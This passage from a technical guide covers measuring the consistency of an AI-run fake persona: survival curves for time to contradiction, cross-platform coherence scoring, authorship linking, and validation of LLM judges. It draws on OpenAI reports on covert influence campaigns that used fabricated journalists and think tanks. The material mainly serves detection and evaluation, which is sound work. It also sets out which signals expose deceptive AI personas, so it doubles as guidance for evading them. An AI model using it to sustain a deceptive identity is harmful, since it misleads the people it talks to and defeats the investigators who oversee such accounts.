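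Personality scores were steadier because each one averages the answers to several questions. On the Big Five traits, scores at the two times correlated at 0.95 and differed by an average of 0.30 on a scale from 1 to 5. If Dana's extraversion rose from 1.8 to 2.1 in a fortnight, that would be ordinary variation, but a rise to 3.5 would need an explanation. Choices in games with real money were less stable, differing by an average of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for random guessing.

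Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, found a similar-looking figure, 81.7%, for 2,058 US adults. They repeated 88 questions from psychology experiments and a shopping survey, sending the second invitation two to four weeks after the first, depending on the question. But they gave partial credit for near misses:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{|x_1 - x_2|}{\text{range}}$$

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two answers, and the range is the highest possible answer minus the lowest. If Dana rates parties 2 out of 5 and later 3 out of 5, she scores 0.75 by this formula, but she would score zero if only identical answers counted.

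Partial credit also raises the score for guessing at random. Subtracting the guessing score *C* from the agreement *A*, and dividing by the most that anyone could gain over guessing, gives

$$\frac{A - C}{1 - C}$$

| | Park and colleagues | Toubia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as agreement | The same answer | The same or a nearby answer |
| Agreement with oneself | 79.5% | 81.7% |
| Random guessing | 35% | 59.2% |
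| Agreement after correction | 0.68 | 0.55 |

Toubia and colleagues describe their figure as in line with the one from Park's group, but the two differ noticeably after correction. The studies used different questions and scoring, so the gap doesn't show that one group of people was less consistent. An evaluator therefore has to score Dana by the same rule as the people she is compared with.

These figures also suggest that a persona can be too consistent. If Dana repeated 98% of her opinions after two weeks, she would be well above the human average. That alone wouldn't prove anything, because an average doesn't show how many individuals reach 98%.

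The two-week figures are a suitable comparison for Dana's opinions, traits and choices, but not for her biography, because people don't normally forget a brother's name in two weeks. An evaluator should therefore hold her fixed facts to a much higher standard of consistency.

### Time to the first contradiction

To measure how long Dana's story stays consistent, a developer can run the same profile ten times for 28 days and record when each run first contradicts itself. Suppose four runs first contradict themselves on days 5, 9, 16 and 22. Two others end without a contradiction on days 12 and 20 because the test partners drop out. The remaining four reach day 28 without one.

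The two runs that stopped are hard to count because nobody knows what would have happened after day 12 or day 20. Treating them as successes gives six clean runs out of ten, or 0.6. Leaving them out gives four out of eight, or 0.5, and discards 32 days in which the persona made no mistake.

*Survival analysis* is a family of statistical methods for studying how long it takes until something happens, and it can use incomplete runs. It treats them as *censored*, meaning that the event hadn't happened when observation ended. The usual estimate, named after Kaplan and Meier, multiplies the shares of runs that get through each day on which a contradiction occurs:

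$$\hat{S}(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here *dᵢ* is the number of runs with their first contradiction on day *tᵢ*, and *nᵢ* is the number still running without one just before. A stopped run counts towards *n* until it stops:

| Day | Runs still clean | What happens | Share that gets through | Estimate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | Contradiction | 9/10 | 0.90 |
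| 9 | 9 | Contradiction | 8/9 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 8 | Run stops | – | 0.80 |
| 16 | 7 | Contradiction | 6/7 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 6 | Run stops | – | 0.69 |
| 22 | 5 | Contradiction | 4/5 | 0.55 |
| 28 | 4 | Test ends | – | 0.55 |

The estimated chance of reaching day 28 without a contradiction is

$$0.9 \times \tfrac{8}{9} \times \tfrac{6}{7} \times \tfrac{4}{5} = 0.55$$

which lies between the two simple counts. Plotting the last column against the day gives a *survival curve*. The area under it, 21.6, is the average number of clean days within the 28-day test. This average is useful here because the curve never falls to 0.5, so the ten runs give no median time to the first contradiction.

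With ten runs, a standard 95% interval for the 0.55 extends from about 0.19 to 0.81. Halving its width would take roughly 40 runs of four weeks each.

### Survival analysis in published tests

Researchers have applied these methods to language models, though over much shorter periods and to other kinds of failure. In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) asked nine models exam-style questions and then challenged each correct answer up to eight times, for example by claiming that experts disagreed. They counted the first wrong answer as the event and censored conversations that stayed correct to the end. They estimated the *hazard*, the chance of failing at a given turn after surviving all earlier turns, which corresponds to *d*/*n* in the table.

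An abrupt change from one user message to the next sharply increased the hazard. A larger total amount of change over the conversation was associated with a lower hazard, which the researchers interpret as a sign that models adapt. Selection could also explain this, since only conversations that have already survived several changes can build up a large total. The first result gives Dana a reason to record what the match had just asked when she slipped. However, eight turns might take her only five minutes, which is far shorter than weeks of contact.

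Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, ran 84,540 trials of a task based on the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, a model either waited for the larger reward or took the smaller one and ended the trial. Models took the smaller reward in about 18% of trials, and roughly a third of those failures came at the first step, which an overall success rate of 82% doesn't show. If Dana's contradictions cluster on day one, that suggests a problem with the profile, whereas a cluster in week four suggests a problem with memory or the growing record.

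Their event is giving up on a commitment, which isn't the same as contradicting a life story. They also report a median time to failure of 17 steps, which can't be the median of the survival curve because 82% of trials never failed. Anyone comparing medians between papers should check what each median describes.

### When the survival curve misleads

The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that runs stop for reasons unrelated to the risk of a contradiction. This is reasonable if a test partner leaves on day 12 because of exams. But if he leaves because Dana has started to sound odd, the run was probably close to failing, and 0.55 is too high. To test how much this matters, the evaluator can assume the worst case, in which both stopped runs would have produced a contradiction before day 28. Only four of the ten runs would then have survived, and the estimate would fall to 0.4.

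The analysis by Gressel and colleagues left out the ten people who withdrew from the study, which raises the same problem as the count that produced 0.5 for Dana. The researchers say these people withdrew for reasons unrelated to the study, but elsewhere they give the reasons as time commitment or interest. Someone who lost interest may well have found a partner unconvincing, so leaving these people out could have made the partners look better than they were.

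False alarms do more damage here than in an ordinary contradiction count, because a single one ends a run. Suppose a judge wrongly reports a contradiction on 2% of days. A persona that never contradicted itself would then appear to survive 28 days with probability

$$0.98^{28} = 0.57$$

which is almost the same as Dana's score. Somebody therefore has to check each first contradiction by hand before it enters the table, and if it turns out to be false, the run continues.

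The curve also favours personas that say little. A Dana who posts one sentence a week will probably go longer without a contradiction than one who sends 200 messages a day, because she makes fewer claims. Plotting the number of claims instead of days on the horizontal axis makes the two easier to compare. Since only the first contradiction counts, a persona that contradicts itself once on day 5 scores worse than one that does so ten times on day 22. The evaluator should therefore report the total number of contradictions next to the curve.

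Even a truthful person's curve would fall, since the judge also found contradictions when Kim and colleagues interviewed real people. Those interviews were much more demanding than ordinary chat, so they can't provide a human curve to compare with Dana's 28 days. To get one, the evaluator would have to ask real people to chat about their own lives for four weeks and score their messages with the same judge.

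## Scoring coherence across several platforms

On the forum, Dana writes that she moved to Leeds in 2015 for her first school job. Her professional profile lists a hospital job in Plymouth from 2014 to 2018. Each account makes sense on its own, and a match who has only her messages sees neither claim. Someone who reads both will notice the conflict, because Plymouth is about 300 miles from Leeds.

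### One record for all accounts

The evaluator finds such conflicts by comparing the claims from every account in the claim record as a single list, then separates conflicts within an account from those between accounts.

Profile pages need extra care because they rarely show when someone wrote them. A forum post has a date, but a job title on a professional profile could be a day old or three years old. The evaluator should save a dated copy of the page at the first visit and every week after that. If Dana's profile still lists the school two weeks after she told a match about a new hospital job, she may not have updated it, and many real people leave old jobs online for longer than that. The Plymouth job is a clearer case because the profile gives its start and end dates.

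Accounts also differ in how much detail they give. Dana might give her location as "Leeds" on the forum, "West Yorkshire" on her professional profile and "up north" in a message. All three can be true, but a judge that treats every difference in wording as a conflict will report three contradictions. An omission isn't a contradiction either. Dana's professional profile doesn't mention her brother, but few professional profiles mention siblings.

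Dana has 20 checkable claims on the forum, 16 in the messaging app and 12 on her professional profile. The number of pairs within the three accounts is

$$\frac{20\times19}{2}+\frac{16\times15}{2}+\frac{12\times11}{2} = 190+120+66 = 376$$

The 48 claims make 1,128 pairs, so the other 752 pairs cross accounts. An evaluator who scored each account alone would miss two thirds of the comparisons, and could find no contradictions in any of the three accounts even if two of them claimed incompatible careers. The share of pairs that cross accounts rises with the number of accounts. With 50 claims spread evenly over five accounts, 1,000 of the 1,225 pairs, or 82%, would cross accounts.

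Because most pairs cross accounts, most flags will too. Suppose the judge flagged 34 pairs in Dana's record, and 24 of them cross accounts. If the conflicts were spread evenly, about 23 would. The judge flagged 3.2% of the pairs across accounts and 2.7% of those within them, a difference too small to show that conflicts are more common between her accounts than within them.

Both rates look low because most pairs are about unrelated things. Dana's skiing accident can't conflict with her job title. A more informative figure is *cross-account agreement*, the share of facts stated on at least two accounts that are the same wherever they appear:

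$$\text{cross-account agreement} = \frac{\text{shared facts with one version}}{\text{all shared facts}}$$

If 12 of Dana's facts appear on more than one account and nine of them match everywhere they appear, her agreement is 0.75, even though the judge passed 97% of the pairs that cross accounts. The evaluator should also report the number of shared facts, here 12, because a persona whose accounts never cover the same subject has none, so its accounts can't contradict each other in this way.

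### Differences of fact and differences of tone

People write differently for an employer and for a friend. The evaluator has to leave those differences out of the contradiction count without also excusing conflicts of fact:

| Professional profile | Messaging app | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| "Dedicated to the wellbeing of every pupil" | "If one more child sneezes on me I'm moving to Norway" | Difference of tone |
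| "Confident speaker at staff training days" | "I'd hide in the kitchen at a party" | Difference of setting, so no contradiction |
| "Based in Leeds" | "I've lived at that school all week" | Exaggeration, so no claim about her address |
| "Qualified as a nurse in 2014" | "I only qualified in 2017" | Contradiction |

The second row may not conflict with Dana's shyness, because she is shy only with strangers in her written profile and she may know the staff well.

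Style still belongs in the evaluation, as long as the evaluator compares like with like. Dana's forum posts in week four should resemble her forum posts in week one, which is the usual test for drift. Whether her forum posts should resemble her professional profile depends on how much real people's writing differs between the two.

Some people also change facts to suit the audience. Someone might be 37 on a forum and 34 on a dating app. If Dana did this, the evaluator would have to count a contradiction, since only one age can be right. But the contradiction would be poor evidence that she doesn't exist, because real people lie about their age too.

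### One persona in surveys, essays, posts and chats

Three studies from 2025 nearly test an identity across platforms, but each leaves out a part that matters for Dana. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) gave five open models personas based on a mood, a job, a personality or a political position. Each persona answered surveys, wrote an 800-word personal story and a batch of 20 Facebook updates, answered single questions, and took part in a short chat in which it gave one answer, received a reply from a second model, and answered once more.

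The surveys came with scoring keys. For everything else, GPT-4o decided which trait each text expressed, such as "introverted" or "extroverted". On 100 texts that the researchers also labelled by hand, agreement with GPT-4o was 0.68 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then measured how scattered the labels were with *entropy*:

$$H = -\frac{\sum_{x\in X}P(x)\log P(x)}{\log|X|}$$

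*X* is the set of possible labels and *P*(*x*) is the share of texts with label *x*. Entropy is 0 if every text gets the same label and 1 if the labels are evenly split. It rises quickly, and is already 0.72 if eight of Dana's ten texts seem introverted and two extroverted.

Reusens and colleagues calculate entropy separately for each type of task and then average the results, which hides inconsistency between task types, the failure that matters across accounts. Suppose a persona named Dana seems introverted in all ten survey runs and extroverted in all ten batches of posts. The entropy is 0 for each task type, so the average is also 0, the score of a perfectly consistent persona. If the evaluator pools the 20 labels first, the entropy is 1. The researchers also report each persona's average position on each trait, which for Dana would be 0.5 out of 1. But a persona that answered at random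 would also score about 0.5, so that figure doesn't distinguish the two.

Their treatment of neutral texts also suits their purpose better than it suits Dana's. If a text shows no sign of a trait, they divide it equally among the possible labels, which raises the entropy. A persona that talks about music without revealing its politics therefore counts as inconsistent. For Llama 3.3 70B, average entropy was 0.07 for personas defined by mood, 0.23 for jobs, 0.27 for personality and 0.40 for politics. They attribute much of the variation in the political scores to tasks in which politics seldom comes up.

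Surveys, essays and social media posts gave more consistent results than single questions and chats. In single questions and chats, consistency did not differ significantly between assigned and unassigned traits, so a survey of Dana is a poor substitute for reading her messages.

Unless told otherwise, the models tended to sound happy, agreeable, conscientious and open. Qwen 2.5 32B made the nurse and every other job persona except the economist seem extroverted. Dana's shyness goes against this stereotype, so it may be one of the first traits to differ between her accounts.

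The study measures traits but not biographical details, so none of these scores would change if a persona had a sister in its essay and only a brother in its Facebook updates. The personas also had no real accounts or audience, and nothing they wrote had to be consistent with weeks of earlier posts.

### Public, private and fictional settings

*TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models imitate particular people in three settings. The public setting uses replies by 2,000 users of a Chinese microblog, the one labelled private has 2,500 tasks based on Telegram messages in several languages, and the third has 1,187 pieces of speech by characters from eight novels. The model reads a sample of the person's earlier messages, or a character's profile and past speech, and then responds to something new. In one version, it picks the person's real reply from four options. In the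 other, it writes a reply, and GPT-5 judges it by choosing the best match for it from a set of options and by rating its similarity to the real reply from 1 to 5.

The ranges cover seven models:

| Setting | Picks the real reply (chance 25%) | Written reply chosen as best match | Rating of written reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public posts | 35% to 54% | 24% to 39% | 2.4 to 2.8 |
| Telegram messages | 39% to 84% | 40% to 54% | 1.5 to 1.7 |
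| Characters in novels | 44% to 90% | 45% to 53% | 1.7 to 2.0 |

Du and colleagues conclude that models do best with fictional characters, which is true in most cases on the first two measures. But all seven models got their highest ratings for public posts, where they did worst on those two measures. The settings also differ in language, in the people imitated and in how the researchers produced the wrong options, so the gaps between rows can't show how a change of platform affects a persona.

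Across all settings, models were weakest on tone and on recalling personal details, and stronger on vocabulary and opinions. If Dana's accounts followed the same pattern, they would share her favourite words and her views on camping but contradict one another about what happened to her wrist.

The human comparison is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Three people tried 50 of the public items, and their majority vote was right on 33, three more than GPT-5. They were also guessing what a stranger would write, so their score doesn't measure how consistent people are when they write as themselves.

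No one appears in more than one of the three settings, so Du and colleagues never test whether a single identity stays consistent across them. The Telegram tasks come nearest, because they involve people who were active in at least three channels and the history includes messages from other channels. But the published results give one score for the whole setting and don't show whether models did worse when the relevant message came from another channel. Scoring these users' messages for contradictions across channels would still give part of the human baseline that Dana's cross-account results need.

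### Persona fidelity in political replies

*AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) studies the kind of text that influence operations produce. Four small models each played eight political personas, from far left to far right, and replied to 180 discussions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite arguments against their own opinions. In each discussion, every persona replied once to the original post and once to the comment that had changed the poster's mind. This produced 11,520 replies, none of which were posted online.

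A language model then scored each reply from 1 to 5 on communication style, tone and political stance. *Persona fidelity* is the average:

$$PF = \frac{\text{style}+\text{tone}+\text{stance}}{3}$$

The four models' fidelity scores averaged between 3.9 and 4.4. A reply with perfect style and tone that argues for the wrong side might still score 5, 5 and 2, for a fidelity of 4.0, so anyone using the measure should report the three parts separately. The judge, Qwen3-30B, also wrote some of the replies, and no person checked its scores. It didn't obviously favour its own replies, which received the lowest fidelity when it judged them without context.

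Olejnik also had the judge score the same replies with and without the surrounding discussion. Including the discussion lowered one persona's average by 0.59 points and raised another's by 0.47. So if the judge gets whole threads for Dana's forum posts but only isolated lines from her messages, the accounts may score differently for that reason alone. It should get a similar amount of context for each.

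One of Olejnik's main conclusions is that the personas were excessively consistent, and that this could help expose them. He suggests scrutinising accounts whose stance and rhetoric hardly vary between contexts. The idea is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. It doesn't measure how consistent real Reddit users are, so there is no baseline for deciding how much consistency is too much. The personas also weren't entirely stable. When the far-left and far-right ones answered a counter-argument instead of the original post, the share of their replies that the judge classed as extreme rose by 22 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model.

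The replies all come from one forum at one point in time, and the scoring covers political voice but not biography. A persona could claim to be 29 in one thread and 51 in the next without lowering its score. The study therefore supports the narrower claim that small models can maintain a political voice across many topics.

### Deciding whether two accounts belong together

A developer knows which accounts are Dana's, but an outside investigator has to establish that before scoring their coherence, because two accounts that belong to different nurses in Leeds will naturally disagree.

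*Authorship verification* is the task of deciding whether the same person wrote two texts. *Account linking* is the broader task of deciding whether the same person or group controls two accounts, and it can use photographs, posting times and location data as well as text. A basic authorship check works like this:

1. Collect a sample of writing from each account, preferably on similar topics.
2. Measure features of style, as in speaker attribution, including ones that people seldom think about, such as sequences of letters.
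3. Combine the features into a similarity score.
4. Compare the score with those of text pairs whose authors are known.

The fourth step gives the score its meaning. Suppose Dana's forum and messaging accounts reach a similarity that 60% of same-author pairs reach but only 1% of different-author pairs. The *likelihood ratio*, which measures the strength of this evidence, is

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{score}\mid\text{same author})}{P(\text{score}\mid\text{different authors})} = \frac{0.60}{0.01} = 60$$

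Multiplying the odds of a shared author before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. If the investigator's earlier evidence made a shared author as likely as not, the probability rises from 50% to 60/61, or about 98%. If the forum account was instead one of 10,000 equally likely candidates, exactly one of which shares an author with the messaging account, the probability rises from 0.01% to only about 0.6%. A similarity score that nearly confirms a specific suspicion can therefore be of little use when searching a whole platform.

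Language models can compare content as well as style. A model can read a forum account, list what it reveals about the writer, and look for the same details in other accounts without anyone first turning the posts into a table. A rare combination of details, such as being a school nurse in Leeds who broke a wrist skiing at nineteen, is stronger evidence that two accounts have the same writer than a common detail such as having a younger brother.

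Linking accounts by their content can inflate a persona's coherence score. If an investigator accepts only accounts whose biographies match, the contradictory ones are left out, and agreement across the rest will be high because of how they were selected. The investigator should link the accounts with one kind of evidence, such as a shared photograph, and score coherence with another. If that isn't possible, the score should exclude the facts used to link the accounts.

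*TwinVoice* includes a small test of authorship attribution, in which language models pick a user's real reply from four options. Given an average of 15 earlier posts, Claude Sonnet 4, the best of the seven models, was right 54% of the time, about twice the 25% expected from guessing. The test cases were also relatively clear, because Du and colleagues ranked items by how much closer the real reply was to the user's history than the nearest wrong option, and kept the top 2,000 from an initial 8,045 after some further filtering. Linking an ordinary account to one of thousands would be much harder with so little text.

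The same model's 84% on Telegram messages is harder to interpret because the paper describes the wrong options in one place as real replies from similar conversations and in another as text generated by GPT-5. If GPT-5 wrote them, a model could do well by picking the only message that sounded human, without recognising the author.

An invented persona's style can also depend on who it is talking to, as Luo and Laban's search for similar conversations suggested. An authorship check on Dana should therefore include her messages to several people.

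### A style shared by several supposed people

A uniform style makes Dana's accounts look as though one person wrote them. If the same style appears in the accounts of people who supposedly don't know her, it suggests that one operator is behind them all. Here are some invented similarity scores on a scale from 0 to 1, where Tom is supposedly a plumber in Bristol:

| Texts compared | Similarity |
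|---|---|
| A real person's forum posts and private messages (average) | 0.66 |
| Dana's forum posts and private messages | 0.81 |
| Two real people's posts on the same forum (average) | 0.55 |
| Dana's and Tom's posts on the same forum | 0.79 |

Dana is nearly as similar to Tom as she is to herself, so much of the coherence in the first two rows comes from a style the two personas share. A coherence test should therefore include several personas from the same system whenever possible. The useful result is the difference between Dana's similarity to herself and her similarity to the others, which here is only 0.02.

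The results of Reusens and colleagues suggest why such a similarity might arise. If a model defaults to being happy, agreeable and conscientious when the profile doesn't mention those traits, Dana and Tom will share them however much their written profiles differ in other ways.

The same defaults can also mislead an investigator. Unrelated people who use the same model, such as two honest freelancers who have ChatGPT tidy up their articles, may produce similar text. Similar style can therefore reflect a shared tool instead of a shared operator. The investigator needs comparison texts from unrelated users of the same tool and from people who write without one.

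### What investigators compared in 2026

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) shows how investigators put such a case together. The campaign promoted a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute, on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. Some of the accounts carried its name. Others looked like ordinary users, but mainly posted its articles. The investigators made several kinds of comparison:

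| They compared | With | And found |
|---|---|---|
| Text that the operators generated in ChatGPT | Public posts | Matches on five platforms |
| 36 articles linked to the institute's experts | Earlier texts on the internet | 34 copies |
| The named author of an article on migration | Her real career | A professor of food chemistry |
| That author's photograph | A speaker page from 2017 | The same picture |
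| An article's wording | Normal English and German usage | "The Svetofor coalition", from the word for "traffic light" in Russian and some other Slavic languages |

The last comparison concerns Germany's former "traffic-light coalition", a name almost nobody writing in English or German would use. OpenAI thinks the most likely explanation is machine translation from a Slavic language.

Only the first comparison required access to ChatGPT's records. Anyone could have made the others, and they all test the institute against outside evidence. A coherence score based only on what the institute published about itself would have missed them all.

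OpenAI's records also linked accounts that presented themselves as separate. One user had generated logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Türkiye, and had repeatedly asked for summaries of the channels in Russian. An outside investigator would have had less evidence, though one channel that posed as an American outlet described itself in unidiomatic English. Even with its records, OpenAI couldn't determine how a handful of real people in Israel who may have represented the institute were connected to the operators in Russia.

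One group of operators can also run many characters. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that invented personas of both US residents and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. Each persona could be perfectly coherent, so an investigator has to compare them to discover that they belong together.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed the seven fabricated journalists and a second false think tank. The journalist with the Iran-based Instagram account was called Ervin B. Hoskins, and The Straits Times adds that his X account was connected through an Android app in West Asia. Data from two platforms therefore independently cast doubt on his biography. An American freelancer working in the region could leave the same traces, so location data works best alongside other evidence. OpenAI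 could also see the accounts that had used ChatGPT on the articles.

The seven bylines appeared on almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. Some of that success had little to do with how coherent the personas were. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT is already being weaponized to publish war propaganda in US newsrooms*, one newspaper's publisher didn't check a writer's identity because he trusted the organisation that sent the article, which the paper had worked with for years.

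The think tank, called the Social Research Center, shows the limits of authorship verification. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reports that the operators appeared to control it through an invented woman named Mia Clark. But its staff in Latin America were real. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* describes how they interviewed experts and wrote reports, apparently without knowing that they were working for a Russian operation. A style comparison of those reports would correctly find several authors, but it would not show that a single operation was directing them.

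The operators' internal reports, which they wrote with ChatGPT, mentioned the centre by name, but such documents are unreliable for testing a linking method. CNA reports that the operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for without having been involved, and OpenAI couldn't confirm all of their other claims. A test that uses an operator's own list of achievements without confirming each entry separately may therefore penalise a method for correctly leaving out something the operators never did.

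## Checking whether the scores are right and what they predict

Nobody has yet checked how many of the judge's 34 flags on Dana's record are right. Even a correct count would matter little to a fraud team if contradictions didn't affect whether people believed her.

### Comparing the judge with people

To validate a judge, at least two people label a sample of the same items without seeing its verdicts or each other's labels. The evaluator first checks how well the people's labels agree, because no judge can match people who disagree with each other.

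Choosing the sample is harder when contradictions are rare. A random 100 of Dana's 1,128 pairs might contain only one contradiction. Labeling all 34 flagged pairs and a random sample of the rest works better. Suppose people confirm 12 of the flags, then label 200 of the 1,094 unflagged pairs and find one contradiction. Each of the 200 represents about 5.5 unflagged pairs, so the judge probably missed five or six contradictions. The 12 it found would be about 69% of the total. If the 200 had contained none, the estimate would be 100%. Because a single pair can change the estimate by 31 points, the evaluator should combine labels from many runs before quoting a detection rate.

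Labelling whole conversations takes a long time. For *EvolvingWorld* (2026), a role-play system, three people judged each of 60 long simulations. Each judgment took about an hour, for a total of about 180 hours. Dana's four weeks of messages with one match would total 112,000 words. People can label pairs from the claim record much faster, but someone then has to check separately that the record matches the messages.

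In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai and colleagues compared their judge with thirty human annotators. The annotators rated 75 pieces of dialogue from 1 (completely inconsistent) to 6 (completely consistent), and the researchers counted ratings of 4 or more as "consistent". The table shows how often the judge agreed with the annotators on each of the three metrics. The figures in brackets are *Fleiss' kappa*, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

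| Role | Prompt-to-line | Line-to-line | Question-and-answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation partner | 74.6% (0.504) | 94.3% (0.470) | 49.6% (0.504) |
| Student | 90.0% (0.697) | 89.8% (0.713) | 71.9% (0.459) |
| Patient | 88.2% (0.453) | 89.8% (0.671) | 78.2% (0.444) |

On average, the judge agreed with human raters 80.0% of the time (kappa 0.552), while the raters agreed with each other 72.9% of the time (kappa 0.303). Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the judge is more reliable than human raters.

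A judge can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other if the raters make mistakes independently. If each rater got 16% of the items wrong in this way, two raters would agree on 73% of them, and a perfect judge would agree with each rater on 84%. On that assumption, 80% agreement between the judge and a rater is a good result. But raters may also share mistakes, and a judge that made the same ones would appear more accurate than it is.

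Some of the paper's published figures are inconsistent. Its text gives averages of 76.7% agreement and a kappa of 0.400 for the judge, and 69.2% and 0.063 for people, but its tables give different averages. A kappa of 0.063 would mean that people barely agreed beyond chance, so matching their labels would be weak evidence that the judge is right. Kappa also can't be higher than the agreement it corrects, yet the lowest agreement in the table, 49.6%, is listed with a kappa of 0.504, so those two figures probably come from different comparisons.

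Some of the disagreement may come from how the comparison was set up rather than from the judge. People saw the profile, the conversation and the line together, while the judge was given the line without the conversation for one metric and without the profile for another. The cut-off also counts a 3 and a 4 as disagreement, but a 4 and a 6 as agreement.

### How well judges score role-play

*PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a judge can recognise who is speaking. Each item is a short exchange from a novel, a Chinese screenplay or an educational video, and the judge picks the second speaker from four or five candidates. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time, while 20 people averaged 90.8%.

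The gap between human and model scores is probably smaller in ordinary dialogue. The researchers kept only items on which another model, Qwen-max, gave the right answer a probability of 50% or less, which cut more than 110,000 items to 28,565. People then answered a sample that DeepSeek-R1 had got confidently wrong. Zhou and colleagues argue that the human score is conservative because these items are so hard. However, choosing items that models fail also exaggerates the models' weakness. The models date from mid-2025, and Dana's judge already has the speaker's identity.

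Gemini, for example, wrongly attributed a line by Ron Weasley to Hermione Granger because the line had a measured tone, although the other speaker had just been thinking about Ron. A judge that relies on tone in this way might accept a false claim because it sounds like Dana. Two models with extra training on role-play also did worse than the general models they came from, so skill at playing characters is no reason to choose a model as a judge.

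Newer judges can agree with people on some role-play scores almost as closely as people agree with each other. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), GPT-5.1's scores on 200 role-play queries correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two people, whose scores correlated with each other at 0.88. But correlation doesn't reflect constant differences, so a judge that gave every reply exactly one point more than a person did would still correlate perfectly with that person.

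In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with people on general tasks, but only 27 also passed a test of agreement based on kappa. In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games* (2026), three language models used as judges correlated strongly with one another, but their kappas were only 0.47 and 0.58 on two tasks with no single right answer.

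Getting the same verdict from a judge twice doesn't show that the verdict is right, either. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compares judges with people on 300 answers to general questions and finds that a judge's verdicts can be very stable yet have only limited agreement with people's. If the judge misreads Dana's message about her cat, it may make the same mistake every time.

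*Persistent Personas?* had one researcher check 250 of the judge's ratings across five kinds of test, including conversation replies. The researcher found fair agreement with the judge on most of the five. With only one human rater, we can't tell how often a second person would also have disagreed with the judge where the researcher did.

### Why kappa misleads when contradictions are rare

Suppose two raters label 100 of Dana's messages:

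| | Rater B: consistent | Rater B: contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: consistent** | 94 | 3 |
| **Rater A: contradiction** | 3 | 0 |

They agree on 94 messages, so their observed agreement *A* is 0.94. *Cohen's kappa* corrects this for *C*, the agreement expected by chance, using the same formula as for the two-week surveys, (*A* − *C*)/(1 − *C*).

Each rater calls 97% of the messages consistent. Two people who did so at random would agree with probability

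$$C = 0.97^2 + 0.03^2 = 0.9418$$

which gives a kappa of about −0.03, slightly worse than chance.

*Gwet's AC1* has the same form but estimates chance agreement differently. With π as the average share of messages that the raters call contradictions, here 0.03,

$$C = 2\pi(1-\pi) = 0.0582$$

and AC1 is about 0.94. Kappa assumes that almost all the agreement on consistent messages could be luck, while AC1 assumes that hardly any of it is.

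Kim and colleagues chose AC1 because of this imbalance. Five people labelled 200 turns from four interviews, and the average AC1 between them was 0.885. The judge's AC1 against the same people was 0.829, the highest of 13 models. That figure may be slightly optimistic, since the researchers used the same turns to choose the judge.

Neither −0.03 nor 0.94 measures whether a rater can detect real contradictions. These two raters never flagged the same message, and the table doesn't show which of them, if either, was right. A judge that called every message consistent would never find a contradiction, yet its AC1 with rater A would be 0.97, higher than rater B's.

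The same judge can also get very different scores on different samples. Suppose it flags 90% of real contradictions (its *sensitivity*, another name for recall) and 2% of compatible pairs (its *false positive rate*):

| | Half the pairs are contradictions | 1.2% are contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the truth | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Kappa | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| AC1 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Contradictions found | 90% | 90% |
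| Flags that are right | 98% | 34% |

The judge is equally good in both columns. Kappa falls because contradictions are rare, while AC1 rises even though two thirds of the flags are now wrong. Evaluators should therefore report sensitivity and the false positive rate with any agreement score.

### How many of Dana's 34 flags are real

These two error rates make it possible to correct the count. If *k* pairs are real contradictions, the judge should flag 90% of them and 2% of the rest:

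$$0.9k + 0.02(1{,}128-k) = 34$$

The solution is *k* = 13 true cases. The judge flagged about 12 of them, so about 22 of its 34 flags are false.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which statisticians have used for medical tests since 1978. In general form it is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p}+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

Here *p̂* is the share of items flagged, *q*₁ is the sensitivity, and *q*₀ is the *specificity*, or one minus the false positive rate. The result, *θ̂*, is the estimated share of real contradictions. For Dana it is 1.15%, or 13 pairs.

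*k* depends heavily on the false positive rate. It would be about 26 if the rate were 1% instead of 2%, and close to zero if the rate were 3%. Sensitivity matters much less, since lowering it from 90% to 80% raises *k* only to 15. Measuring a false positive rate of 2% to within one percentage point takes about 750 compatible pairs labelled by hand.

Lee and colleagues also include the uncertainty in the judge's error rates, which evaluators often leave out. The variance of the estimate is approximately

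$$\frac{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+(1-\hat{\theta})^2\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\hat{\theta}^2\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

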